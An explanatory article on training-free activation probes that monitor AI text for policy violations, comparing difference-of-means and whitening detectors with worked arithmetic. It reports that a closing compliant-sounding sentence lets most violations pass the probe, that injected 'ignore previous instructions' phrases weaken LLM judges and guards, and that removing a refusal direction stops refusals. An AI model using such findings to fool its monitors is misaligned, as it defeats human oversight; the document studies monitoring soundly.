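# Training-free activation probes for compliance monitoring: calibration from few labelled examples and the baselines they must beat

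## What is a training-free activation probe, and what is it meant to monitor?

A training-free activation probe is a small function that scores a text using some of the numbers, called activations, that a language model computes while processing it. In compliance monitoring, the score should indicate whether the text complies with a written rule, which may come from data protection law, financial regulation or a company's own policies. The probe's parameters are averages and similar statistics computed from a few labelled examples, so building one takes no training run. Its main appeal is that a company could check everything its model processes at almost no extra cost.

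### The decision a monitor has to get right

Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within ninety days, and a record shows that it kept one customer's data for four hundred days. Recognizing that the company broke the rule requires finding the limit in the rule and comparing it with the matching number in the record. Both texts are needed, because the company would have complied if the limit had been five hundred days or if it had kept the data for only sixty. Real rules also have exceptions that change the limit, such as a court order to preserve evidence.

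The text must also contain the facts that determine whether a policy was broken. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that break a policy because they can't see a relevant fact, such as that a file is for the HR department only or that a contact is no longer active. In one condition, the prompt included the organisation's rules but not those facts. A compliance monitor that works from the same text lacks the same facts, and no scoring method can recover missing information such as an unrecorded storage date.

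Companies usually monitor compliance with a guard model, an LLM judge or an activation probe. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate language model fine-tuned to classify texts as safe or unsafe. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* that such guards work from a fixed list of harms and adapt poorly to organisational policies, which depend on context and change often. Some newer guards, such as the DynaGuard family, accept a policy that the user writes. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the rule and the case in a prompt and returns a verdict. It can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it into the prompt, but every case requires a full run of the judge. An activation probe needs no second model if the monitored model's internal activations are available.

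### What the probe reads, and why the reading is cheap

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has sixteen layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has eighty layers and 8,192 numbers.

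Compliance probes usually read the activation at the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only that activation can reflect the whole text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives some support for this choice, though its experiment tested simple statements of fact, not compliance. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from a true version that named Toronto instead, and measured how far each swap pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". The effective swaps were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark infer that the model stores information about the whole statement at its last word and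 full stop.

The simplest probes multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the products. For an activation of 2,048 numbers, this takes about four thousand arithmetic operations per text, while running a model with a billion parameters takes roughly two billion per token. The probe therefore adds very little computation if the model has already processed the text and the activation was saved.

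In a test by Rachmil and colleagues on a hundred conversations, probing added 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation when they could reuse existing activations, and 0.92 to 0.98 seconds when they first had to run the conversation through a stand-in model. GPT-4o-mini as a judge took 1.47 seconds, and the guard model DynaGuard-8B took 2.71. An outside auditor who has only the transcripts needs the stand-in model, and so saves much less time than a company monitoring its own model.

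In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested linear probes for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Their probes, which were not training-free, performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. That is a modest standard, but the probes met it with almost no added computation. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both.

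In most published tests on compliance, the model processes a finished text about a case, or a conversation that another model produced, and the probe scores the resulting activations. Rachmil and colleagues had to work this way on their main test set because it contains only the conversations and gives no access to the models that produced them. Good results in such tests show that a model's activations differ between texts about violations and texts about compliant conduct. They do not show whether the activations also differ when the model itself is about to break a rule.

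### Training-free is not label-free

Rachmil and colleagues use "training-free" to mean without gradient-based optimisation, fine-tuning or updates to the model's parameters. (Gradient-based optimisation, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error.) They add that the method still needs a small labelled set to choose the layer and set the threshold. A difference-of-means probe needs labels even earlier, because it compares the average activation of compliant texts with that of violating ones.

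The labels also don't have to come from human annotators. For each rule, Rachmil and colleagues had GPT-4o write a prompt with one response that complies and one that does not. This makes labelled examples easy to produce, but the probe then depends on the kinds of violations GPT-4o writes, so the examples are worth auditing. The team checked a hundred of them by hand.

A probe can also be trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced for detecting truth, takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and optimises a direction that keeps them far apart, without using labels for which statement is true. "Training-free" and "label-free" are therefore separate properties, and the compliance probes discussed here are only training-free.

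### Scoring a detector on ten cases

In a hypothetical example, a detector gives each of ten cases a risk score from 0 to 100. The four violations score 90, 80, 60 and 30. The six compliant cases score 70, 50, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores as riskier than a randomly chosen compliant case. Four violations and six compliant cases make 24 pairs, and the violation scores higher in 20 of them. In the other four, the violation at 60 scores below the compliant case at 70, and the violation at 30 scores below the compliant cases at 70, 50 and 40. The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

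Acting on the scores requires a threshold. Recall is the share of violations that the threshold flags. The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, and F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Flag every score above | Violations flagged | Compliant cases flagged | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
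|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Thresholds of 75 and 45 give the same F1, but a compliance officer is unlikely to consider them equivalent. A threshold of 75 raises no false alarms but misses half the violations, and lowering it to 45 catches one more violation but adds two false alarms. A threshold of 95 would flag nothing, though the AUROC would still be 0.83.

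Rachmil and colleagues had the same problem with fifty records of an AI agent handling airline bookings. Their probe ranked the records well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its F1 at the threshold carried over from calibration was lower than GPT-4o-mini's. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but it still has to be found.

### What a bag-of-words model can and cannot pick up

A bag-of-words model is a classifier whose only input is which words occur in a text and how often. It usually applies TF-IDF weights, which give more importance to words that are rare across the collection. This input omits word order and any connection between a number and the thing it measures.

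If the two numbers in the deletion example were swapped, so that the rule allowed four hundred days and the record showed ninety, the verdict would change from violation to compliant. But if the classifier counts words in the rule and record as a single text, it would have to return the same score, because the counts would not change.

A bag-of-words model can't be trusted to judge compliance, but it can still do well on a test set. If the people who wrote the violations tended to use words like "failed" or "unauthorised", word counts alone will separate many of the cases without any comparison of rule and record. A probe's good score on that test set would then be hard to interpret, because activations also carry information about word choice. The bag-of-words model is therefore a useful baseline.

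### Where difference-of-means probes come from

Researchers were reading concepts from models' activations before they applied the idea to compliance. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues set out a general programme whose targets included truthfulness, morality, emotion and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the basic technique. The researcher prompts the model to consider how much of a concept a text contains, records the activations for many texts and takes differences between pairs of them. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Researchers can instead fit a linear probe to labels.

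Marks and Tegmark simplified this to a subtraction, which they called mass-mean probing. With μ⁺ as the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ as the average over false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark argue for subtracting averages by pointing to a weakness of logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, the boundary that best separates the examples is tilted away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. Logistic regression looks for that boundary, so it learns the tilt. Subtracting averages avoids the tilt when the unrelated feature varies independently of truth, because the feature then contributes equally to both averages and drops out. The tilt helps on new data from the same source, and Marks and Tegmark restore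 it for that case with a correction for the data's covariance. The result coincides with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. In their tests, the simple probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more causal effect on the model's answers than those from logistic regression.

The argument holds only if the other feature is independent of the label; otherwise, the subtraction keeps that feature. Marks and Tegmark found a likely case with negated sentences. In a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. One explanation they consider is that the activations partly encode how closely a city and a country are associated. A close association goes with true statements like "Paris is in France" but with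 false ones like "Paris is not in France". A compliance probe could have the same problem if, for example, the violating examples have a harsher tone than the compliant ones.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the resulting direction from the model's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that a difference of means can find a direction the model uses, at least for a behaviour that developers deliberately trained into it.

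### From truth and refusal to written rules

Work on written policies followed in 2025 and 2026. Rachmil and colleagues model what compliant activations look like and use a whitening score to measure distance from them, treating a large distance as a sign of violation. Their best F1 on DynaBench, a set of conversations with organisational policies attached, was 86.0%, against 73.1% for the best DynaGuard model. When they read activations from Mistral-7B instead of Qwen2.5-7B, F1 fell to 66.8%. *AASE* (2026) includes a component for enterprise policies in a wider safety framework, but its probes are trained.

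The fullest study so far is *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), by Sadhu and colleagues at Lexsi Labs. Their probe, the Internal Compliance Score (ICS), is a difference of means computed at the last token, and a higher score means more compliant. They tested it on rules and scenarios from twenty domains, including the EU's data protection regulation and the content policies of Reddit and GitHub. The average AUROC was 0.952, but the score barely changed when they deleted the rule.

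The study is a preprint from August 2026, and as of early October it has no known outside replication or later version. Most of its experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. Sadhu and colleagues also repeated the basic detection test on eleven other models of up to 72 billion parameters, with average AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.964, so model size is a weaker objection to that result than to the others. The tables do not always agree. An LLM judge described the same way in two tables has an AUROC of 0.912 in one and 0.901 in the other, which is a small gap but a reason not to rely on the third decimal.

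Some independent evidence is consistent with this, although it concerns harmful requests rather than written rules. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on models from three families, each with seven to eight billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and harmless requests came from contrasting sources. It fell to 0.590 to 0.690 on the full set of matched pairs, where the wording was similar and the context determined whether a request was harmful.

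## How does a handful of labelled examples become a detector?

Labelled examples determine the direction, layer and threshold of a difference-of-means probe. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) build ICS using separate examples for each of the three, and hold back a further set for the final test.

### Building ICS step by step

The examples for all twenty domains come from OmniCompliance, a collection of cases. Each case has a rule, a scenario and a line stating the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000 for privacy violations. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the outcome line because it gives away the answer. Each domain has 73 to 500 labelled pairs, which they split into slices of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, with no text in more than one slice.

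1. Run every text in the 40% slice through the model and save the activation at the last token after each layer. The vector that enters the first layer is also a candidate, so each text yields seventeen activations in the sixteen-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.
2. At each layer, average the activations of the compliant texts to get μ⁺ and those of the violating texts to get μ⁻.
3. Subtract the averages and divide by the length of the result. This gives a direction d of length 1:

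   d = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

4. Score any text x by projecting its activation a(x) onto that direction, so that the numbers in d serve as the probe's fixed weights:

   ICS(x) = a(x) · d

5. Score the texts in the first 20% slice at every layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
6. Set the threshold on the second 20% slice.
7. Score the last 20% slice once and report the result.

In a domain with 500 pairs, 200 are used to compute the direction, and 100 each to choose the layer, set the threshold and test the probe. The abstract describes a probe built from ten pairs, but the average AUROC of 0.952 comes from using all the pairs set aside for the direction. Ten pairs do nearly as well. Using one fixed layer for all twenty domains lowers AUROC by less than 0.01.

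A higher ICS means more compliant because of the order of subtraction in step 3. Guard models usually give higher scores to riskier texts, and confusing the two conventions would turn an AUROC of 0.952 into 0.048. Sadhu and colleagues made such a sign error during development and found it because their code compares every AUROC with a reference calculation.

### A worked example with two numbers per activation

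Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to follow the calculation. Suppose that two compliant texts have the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two violating texts have (0, −2) and (2, −2). The compliant average is (4, 2) and the violating average is (1, −2). Subtracting the violating average from the compliant one gives (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

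The compliant average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and the violating average scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The midpoint is 1.5. A new case with activation (2, 0) scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is below 1.5, so a threshold at the midpoint flags it.

Measuring distances gives the same verdict. The new case is √5, or about 2.24, away from the violating average and √8, or about 2.83, away from the compliant one. The two methods agree for every possible activation x, because

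‖x − μ⁻‖² − ‖x − μ⁺‖² = 2 × ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ × (score of x − midpoint)

For the new case, the left side is 5 − 8 = −3 and the right side is 2 × 5 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −3. The left side is negative when x is closer to the violating average, and the right side is negative when x scores below the midpoint, so the conditions are equivalent. ICS with a midpoint threshold is therefore nearest-centroid classification, which assigns each case to the class with the closer average. Statisticians knew this method long before language models, and *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) lists it as the mean difference or centroid method.

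### What the simple version assumes about spread

The difference of means takes no account of how much the examples vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis does, and its direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each number varies among examples of the same class and how the numbers vary together. If every number varies equally and independently, Σ is the identity matrix or a multiple of it, and the formula reduces to the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the same condition: the two directions coincide when the class covariances are equal and spherical.

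The four activations in the example don't meet this condition. Within each class, the first number lies 1 above or below its average, while the second doesn't vary. The second number therefore separates the classes more reliably, and linear discriminant analysis should give it more weight. But the formula can't be used here, because a covariance matrix with zero variance in one direction has no inverse.

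Real probes run into the same obstacle. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain, the covariance matrix has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, but researchers estimate it from fewer examples than that. Their solution is to add a constant λ to the variance in every direction:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

A very large λ returns the direction to the difference of means, while a small λ gives the covariance more weight. With λ = 0.5, the direction in the example is (3/1.5, 4/0.5) = (2, 8), which weights the second number much more heavily than (3, 4) does. This can change how a case is classified. A case at (1, 0.5) scores 1.0 on the original direction, below the midpoint of 1.5. On the adjusted direction, which is proportional to (1, 4), it scores 3, above the midpoint of 2.5.

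Sadeghi and Becker compared such directions on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction for detecting a concept was shifted from the difference of means towards the covariance-adjusted direction. The best direction for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does, was closer to the difference of means. A good detector therefore need not use the direction that most affects the model's behaviour.

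The midpoint threshold also assumes that the two classes have bell-shaped distributions, equal covariance and equal frequency, the conditions under which *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) derives it. Sadhu and colleagues found that the two classes do not spread equally along their direction, which is partly why AUROC is their main measure. The midpoint still classified 90.3% of cases correctly on average within a domain.

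Equal frequency holds in their test data, where half the cases are violations, but it would be a strange assumption about a company's daily records. In the example, the scores within each class lie 0.6 above or below the class average, a variance of 0.36. If only one case in a hundred were a violation, the threshold with the fewest expected errors would be

1.5 − 0.36 × ln(99) / 5 ≈ 1.17

The new case scores 1.2 and would now pass, although nothing about it has changed. A company that considers a missed violation worse than a false alarm has reason to move the threshold back up.

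### Which design choices matter

Sadhu and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the average AUROC over the twenty domains. Some changes affected where in a layer the probe reads. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which ICS normally reads.

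| Version of the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published version: last token, residual stream, ordinary mean | 0.952 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.853 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.885 |
| Average over response tokens only | 0.932 |
| Attention output at the last token | 0.956 |
| Feed-forward output at the last token | 0.951 |
| Median in place of the mean | 0.951 |
| Mean after trimming 20% of the values | 0.951 |

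Only the choice of tokens makes much difference. Averaging over all tokens significantly lowered the AUROC in fifteen of the twenty domains, and in nine of the twenty the probe was then not clearly better than random directions with the same choice of layers. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the last token separates true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum over tokens in all three of their models. The attention output did slightly better than the published version in fifteen domains, but not significantly in any. The medians and trimmed means suggest that the averages do not depend on a few extreme examples.

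An activation vector's length also affects its score. The projection equals that length times the cosine of the vector's angle to the direction, so the new case at (2, 0) scores 2 × 0.6. If vectors were longer for some irrelevant reason, such as the amount of text, their scores would change too. Text length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.566 on this data. Dividing each score by the vector's length leaves only the angle, and this hardly changed the result on the main model (0.953 instead of 0.952), so vector length isn't what makes the probe work. Sadhu and colleagues state that the difference is at most 0.001 for every model, but their table lists 0.953 and 0.957 for Qwen3-8B, a difference of 0.004.

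### The probe depends on how the text ends

The order of the text affects the detector's AUROC far more than the wording does. When Sadhu and colleagues paraphrased the instruction around the rule and scenario, cut it to one line or put everything into the model's own chat format, the AUROC stayed at about 0.947. When they reordered the text so that it ended with the rule instead of the scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.668. The last token's activation seems to depend heavily on the most recent passage, although it can in principle reflect everything before it.

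Adding a single sentence to the text had similar results. A sentence at the start that stated the opposite verdict had almost no effect. But a sentence at the end, written in the tone of compliant text, made the probe pass 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught. The same addition changed only 3.4% of a bag-of-words model's verdicts, since one sentence barely changes the text's word counts.

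A closing phrase changes the score less when the text is longer. A thirteen-token phrase raised the score by 2.2 on the short case texts but by only 0.10 on model responses of around a thousand tokens. Part of that difference is an artefact, because the length limit cut the phrase off in 19% of the long responses.

The format of the monitored text therefore affects the probe's score. The case has to come last, and the text has to follow the same order in calibration and monitoring. Anyone who can add a closing remark to a record may be able to change its score without changing the facts.

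### Whitening: measuring distance from compliant cases

The whitening score of Rachmil and colleagues measures distance from compliant activations, so the method needs violating examples only to choose a layer and a threshold. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Kimin Lee and colleagues, 2018) took a similar approach earlier with image classifiers, detecting abnormal inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known class. This distance scales deviations by the data's spread, so a deviation counts as large if it is unusual for that class.

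Suppose that compliant activations average (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and that the two numbers vary independently. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. Whitening divides each number by its standard deviation, so (2, 0) becomes (1, 0) and scores 1, while (0, 2) becomes (0, 4) and scores 4. The higher score reflects that a deviation like (0, 2) is very rare among compliant texts, while one like (2, 0) is common.

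In real activations the numbers don't vary independently, so the method first finds directions that do. With μ as the average compliant activation, principal component analysis gives directions u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by how much the compliant examples vary along them, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Rachmil and colleagues keep the first fifteen and compute

zᵢ = uᵢ · (x − μ) / σᵢ

score(x) = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₅²)

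This is the Mahalanobis distance within fifteen directions. The restriction is partly necessary because Rachmil and colleagues fit the transformation for each policy category on at most eighty compliant texts. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, but eighty texts can vary in at most seventy-nine directions. The measured spread in every other direction is zero, so we can't divide by it.

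However, keeping only fifteen directions can cause the detector to miss violations. These are the directions in which compliant texts differ most from one another, and violations may not stand out there. If the two-number example kept only its widest direction, the case at (0, 2) would score 0 instead of 4, and the detector would miss it. In practice, the exact number of directions made little difference. With Llama-3.1-8B, F1 stayed between 72.4% and 76.7% when Rachmil and colleagues kept from ten to fifty directions.

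A distance also does not depend on direction, so (0, −2) and (0, 2) in the example both score 4, even if one is a violation and the other is an unusually careful response. The method therefore assumes that unusual texts are likely to be violations. A new kind of customer request could raise the score even when no policy is breached, and a violation that closely resembles ordinary compliant conduct could score low.

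### Calibrating the whitening score

Rachmil and colleagues used a hundred examples for each of twelve policy categories and split each hundred 80/20. They computed the average and spread at every layer from the compliant texts in the larger part. They then used the smaller part, which contained both compliant and violating texts, to choose the layer and the threshold. Making both choices on the same small set can make the calibration results look too good, but the published results come from other conversations. ICS uses a separate slice for each choice.

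The threshold is the one that maximises Youden's statistic, which is recall minus the false positive rate. For the ten risk scores in the introductory example, any threshold between 50 and 60 gives the maximum of 0.58, catching three of the four violations and flagging one of the six compliant cases. The statistic weights the two rates equally, regardless of how much a missed violation or a false alarm costs the company.

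When a new conversation arrives, the method compares its activation with the average activation of each category and uses the settings of the closest one. On DynaBench, using a separate whitening transformation for each category raised AUROC to 0.84, from 0.67 with a single transformation for the whole dataset. This is probably because the activations of compliant texts on many subjects spread widely, so a violation on one subject can still fall within the overall range. The categories don't need to be very fine. When Rachmil and colleagues merged the twelve categories into four broader ones, F1 rose from 75% to 82%.

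The best layer also varies with the type of policy. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC peaked at 0.93 in an early layer for information leakage policies and at 0.98 in a late layer for transaction policies.

Rachmil and colleagues estimate that generating the examples for all twelve categories cost about $20 and that processing them took under three minutes of computing per category. In the main text they say GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, but in the cost estimate they say GPT-4o did. The choice of model may not matter much, because F1 fell by only about one point when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the examples instead.

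### Results on DynaBench

In one DynaBench conversation, the policy requires a landscaping company's agent to grant discounts of up to 15% on request and to refuse larger ones. The agent quotes $10,005, the customer asks for $8,504, and the agent says that the price is final. The benchmark labels this a violation because the customer asked for about 15%. But a 15% discount gives a price of $8,504.25, so the request was 25 cents below the lowest price the policy allowed, and the agent was right to refuse. Judging a case like this requires an exact comparison, which even human labellers can get wrong.

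The whitening results depended heavily on which stand-in model supplied the activations. F1 was 66.8% with Mistral-7B, 75.2% with Gemma-2-9B, 75.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, 78.4% with Qwen3-8B and 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini as a judge reached 70.1%.

Sadhu and colleagues count 49.2% of the 543 test conversations as violations, so a detector that flagged every conversation would reach an F1 of about 66%. Mistral-7B barely exceeds that baseline. The other four models clearly do better, the best of them by twenty points.

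The 86.0% is uncertain because Rachmil and colleagues also report an F1 of 82.2% for whitening on the same model, in a comparison with other methods of detecting unusual inputs. Their abstract seems to use both numbers. Its 9.1-point lead over fine-tuned guards matches 82.2%, and its 16-point lead over LLM judges matches 86.0%. Whitening beats the published baselines with either figure, but the size of its lead is unclear.

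Logistic-regression probes on the same data reached F1 scores of only 44.7% and 63.8%. Flagging every conversation would have scored 66%, so each probe would have done better with a threshold that flagged everything. Their low F1 is therefore partly a threshold problem, and it is weak evidence of how well they ranked the conversations. These scores don't show that compliance is hard to detect with a trained linear probe.

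Rachmil and colleagues also applied whitening to the activations of the three DynaGuard guard models. F1 rose from 65.2% to 77.6% for the smallest, from 72.0% to 78.5% for the middle one and from 73.1% to 80.6% for the largest. They conclude that a guard's activations contain information about compliance that doesn't reach its written verdict. That may be true, but the comparison also favours whitening because its layer and threshold were specific to each category, while the written verdicts had no such adjustment.

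Whitening was less sensitive than the alternatives to instructions hidden in the text. When Rachmil and colleagues added phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions, F1 fell from 75.6% to 72.4% for whitening with Llama-3.1-8B, from 70.1% to 53.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 73.1% to 57.7% for DynaGuard-8B. This is a fairly easy test for a probe, because the phrases target models that write an answer and were not designed to move activations towards the compliant average.

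### Results on airline conversations

Another test of the method used the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools to book, change and cancel flights. Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a thousand conversations that followed or broke the airline's rules. Whitening with Qwen2.5-7B had a much higher F1 than DynaGuard-8B or GPT-4o-mini. The calibration examples came from GPT-5.1, so the probe had to work on text from other models. But models wrote both sets on request, and the violations may be more obvious than those in real work.

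The fifty real agent records are a harder but very small test. τ-bench mainly measures whether an agent uses its tools correctly, and only 25 records contained an actual policy violation. Some failures in the benchmark are not policy violations. In one record, the agent called a tool that didn't exist but followed every airline rule, and the probe correctly classified the record as compliant.

With the threshold from calibration, F1 on these records was 0.67. Half of the fifty records were violations, so flagging every record would give the same F1. But the probe ranked the records well, so about fourteen labelled ones were enough to find a threshold with an F1 of 0.86.

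### Why the two studies disagree about whitening

Sadhu and colleagues tried two ways of accounting for the spread of the data in their probe, a whitened difference of means and linear discriminant analysis with a correction similar to λ. Each significantly improved the probe in at most one of the twenty domains, and the discriminant analysis failed badly with two labelled pairs. Rachmil and colleagues, by contrast, built their whole detector on whitening and report better results than fine-tuned guards.

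Much of this disagreement comes from using the same word for different operations. Sadhu and colleagues compare two classes, so the violating examples already indicate which direction matters, and whitening can only adjust that direction. A few dozen examples also give a poor estimate of a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. Sadeghi and Becker found a gain from a covariance adjustment using larger sets, such as 2,000 reviews for sentiment.

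A detector that describes only the compliant class has no such direction to start from, so it needs another way to decide which deviations count. Without rescaling, the cases (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the example above would look equally suspicious. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the directions, reached an F1 of only 67.2% over all directions, compared with 82.2% over fifteen. A simpler method, which measures the distance to the nearest examples without whitening, reached 78.5%. Limiting the number of directions therefore seems to matter as much as whitening.

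The studies also used texts of very different lengths. Sadhu and colleagues cut every text at 512 tokens. No OmniCompliance case is longer than that, but a typical DynaBench conversation is, so its end was cut off. On DynaBench, using the training data published by Rachmil and colleagues, ICS reached an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Even the best layer, chosen with hindsight, reached only 0.53.

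Sadhu and colleagues explain this by contrasting their last-token reading with the whitening method's "full-context representation". But Rachmil and colleagues also read the last token. The difference is that Rachmil and colleagues read it at the real end of the conversation, while the truncated text may stop before the agent has broken any rule. Whitening did at least as well on long conversations as on short ones, with an F1 of 0.91 for six or more turns and 0.85 for three or fewer.

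Truncation can't be the whole explanation, however. With the same limit of 512 tokens, ICS reached 0.784 on DynaBench when its calibration examples came from other conversations in the test set, where word choice alone predicts most of the labels. The drop from 0.784 to 0.46 must therefore be at least partly due to the calibration data. Incidental differences between the violating and compliant examples, such as their tone, may be absent or reversed in the test conversations. Running ICS on complete DynaBench conversations, and calibrating the whitening score on OmniCompliance's short cases, would help separate the effects of text length, calibration data and scoring method.

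## How many labelled examples are enough?

Ten labelled pairs are usually enough to compute a good direction for ICS if the new cases come from the same domain. Choosing the detector's layer and threshold takes additional labels, and a direction for unfamiliar kinds of text needs many more than ten pairs.

### How accuracy grows with the number of pairs

Sadhu and colleagues recomputed the direction from smaller sets of pairs and measured the average AUROC over the twenty domains. It was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, compared with 0.952 for the full slice of up to 200 pairs. Ten pairs therefore come within 0.013 of the full slice. Even with two pairs, the average is well above the 0.71 for random directions whose layer is chosen using labels.

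The result also depends little on which ten pairs a user draws. Over fifty random draws in each domain, the AUROC had an average standard deviation of 0.014. Sadhu and colleagues report that a user who draws ten pairs at random will get an AUROC within about 0.08 of the typical result. That margin is nearly six times the average standard deviation, so it probably reflects the least stable domains. A company that draws only once, in one domain, should plan for the 0.08 margin.

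It may seem surprising that ten pairs can determine a direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A simple model shows what has to be true for this to work. Suppose that the activations in each class vary equally and independently in d directions, and that the class averages lie δ standard deviations apart. The exact direction would then have an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a δ of about 2.35. Averages over n pairs contain sampling error, which tilts the direction and reduces the separation to about

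δ / √(1 + 2d/(nδ²))

With d = 2,048 and ten pairs, the separation would be 0.27 and the AUROC about 0.58. Matching the measured AUROC of 0.939 requires a d of about 4.4. The same d predicts 0.893 for two pairs and 0.945 for twenty, close to the measured 0.888 and 0.947. The model is crude, but it suggests that these activations vary mainly in a handful of directions, which would let a few examples average out most of the noise.

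### Counting every label

In the ten-pair experiments, only the direction was computed from ten pairs. The slices used to choose the layer and the threshold kept their full size. In a domain with 500 pairs, the detector therefore used 10 + 100 + 100 = 210 pairs, or 420 labelled texts. In the smallest domain, with 73 pairs, it used about 40. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the ranking result needed 110 pairs in the largest domains.

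Sadhu and colleagues contrast twenty pairs for ICS with the ten thousand to a hundred thousand labelled examples that a guard model needs. A fairer figure for ICS in a large domain is 220 pairs, which is still a tiny fraction of that.

A company could probably use fewer labelled examples. Since ICS does almost as well with one fixed layer, a layer that worked for earlier rules may work for a new one. Setting the threshold at the midpoint between the two class averages needs no labels beyond those used to find the direction. A detector with both shortcuts would need only ten new pairs, but Sadhu and colleagues tested the shortcuts separately. Finding the fixed layer also required labelled cases from other domains.

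The company would also need labelled cases to check whether the finished probe works, and this can take more labels than computing the probe's direction. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.95 measured on ten test pairs has a standard error of about 0.05, so a much worse probe could easily get the same result by luck. With a hundred pairs, the standard error is about 0.02.

The main comparison with guard models lists the full version of ICS with "10 pairs", which obscures how many labelled examples it used. That number matters when results are close, as they are here. Latent Policy Guard, a four-billion-parameter guard that accepts a custom policy, has an AUROC of 0.943 on the same cases, below the full version of ICS but slightly above the ten-pair version.

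The same doubt applies to a test in which Sadhu and colleagues rebuilt the probe on nine models, several of them fine-tuned for medicine, code or finance. They say they refit each probe on ten pairs, but the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B (0.962) and Qwen3-8B (0.953) are exactly those they report elsewhere for the full slices. Either ten pairs did as well as the full slice on both models, or these refits also used more than ten pairs.

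### Ten pairs are not enough for unfamiliar sources

A company may want to calibrate a probe once and use it on kinds of text missing from the calibration data. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with eleven sources, including OmniCompliance, three sets of professional questions and several safety benchmarks. For each source, they computed one direction from the other ten and tested it on that source. In the smaller conditions, they drew the pairs three times.

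| Pairs used for the direction | Mean AUROC on the unseen source | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in total | 0.556 | ±0.050 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 | ±0.041 |
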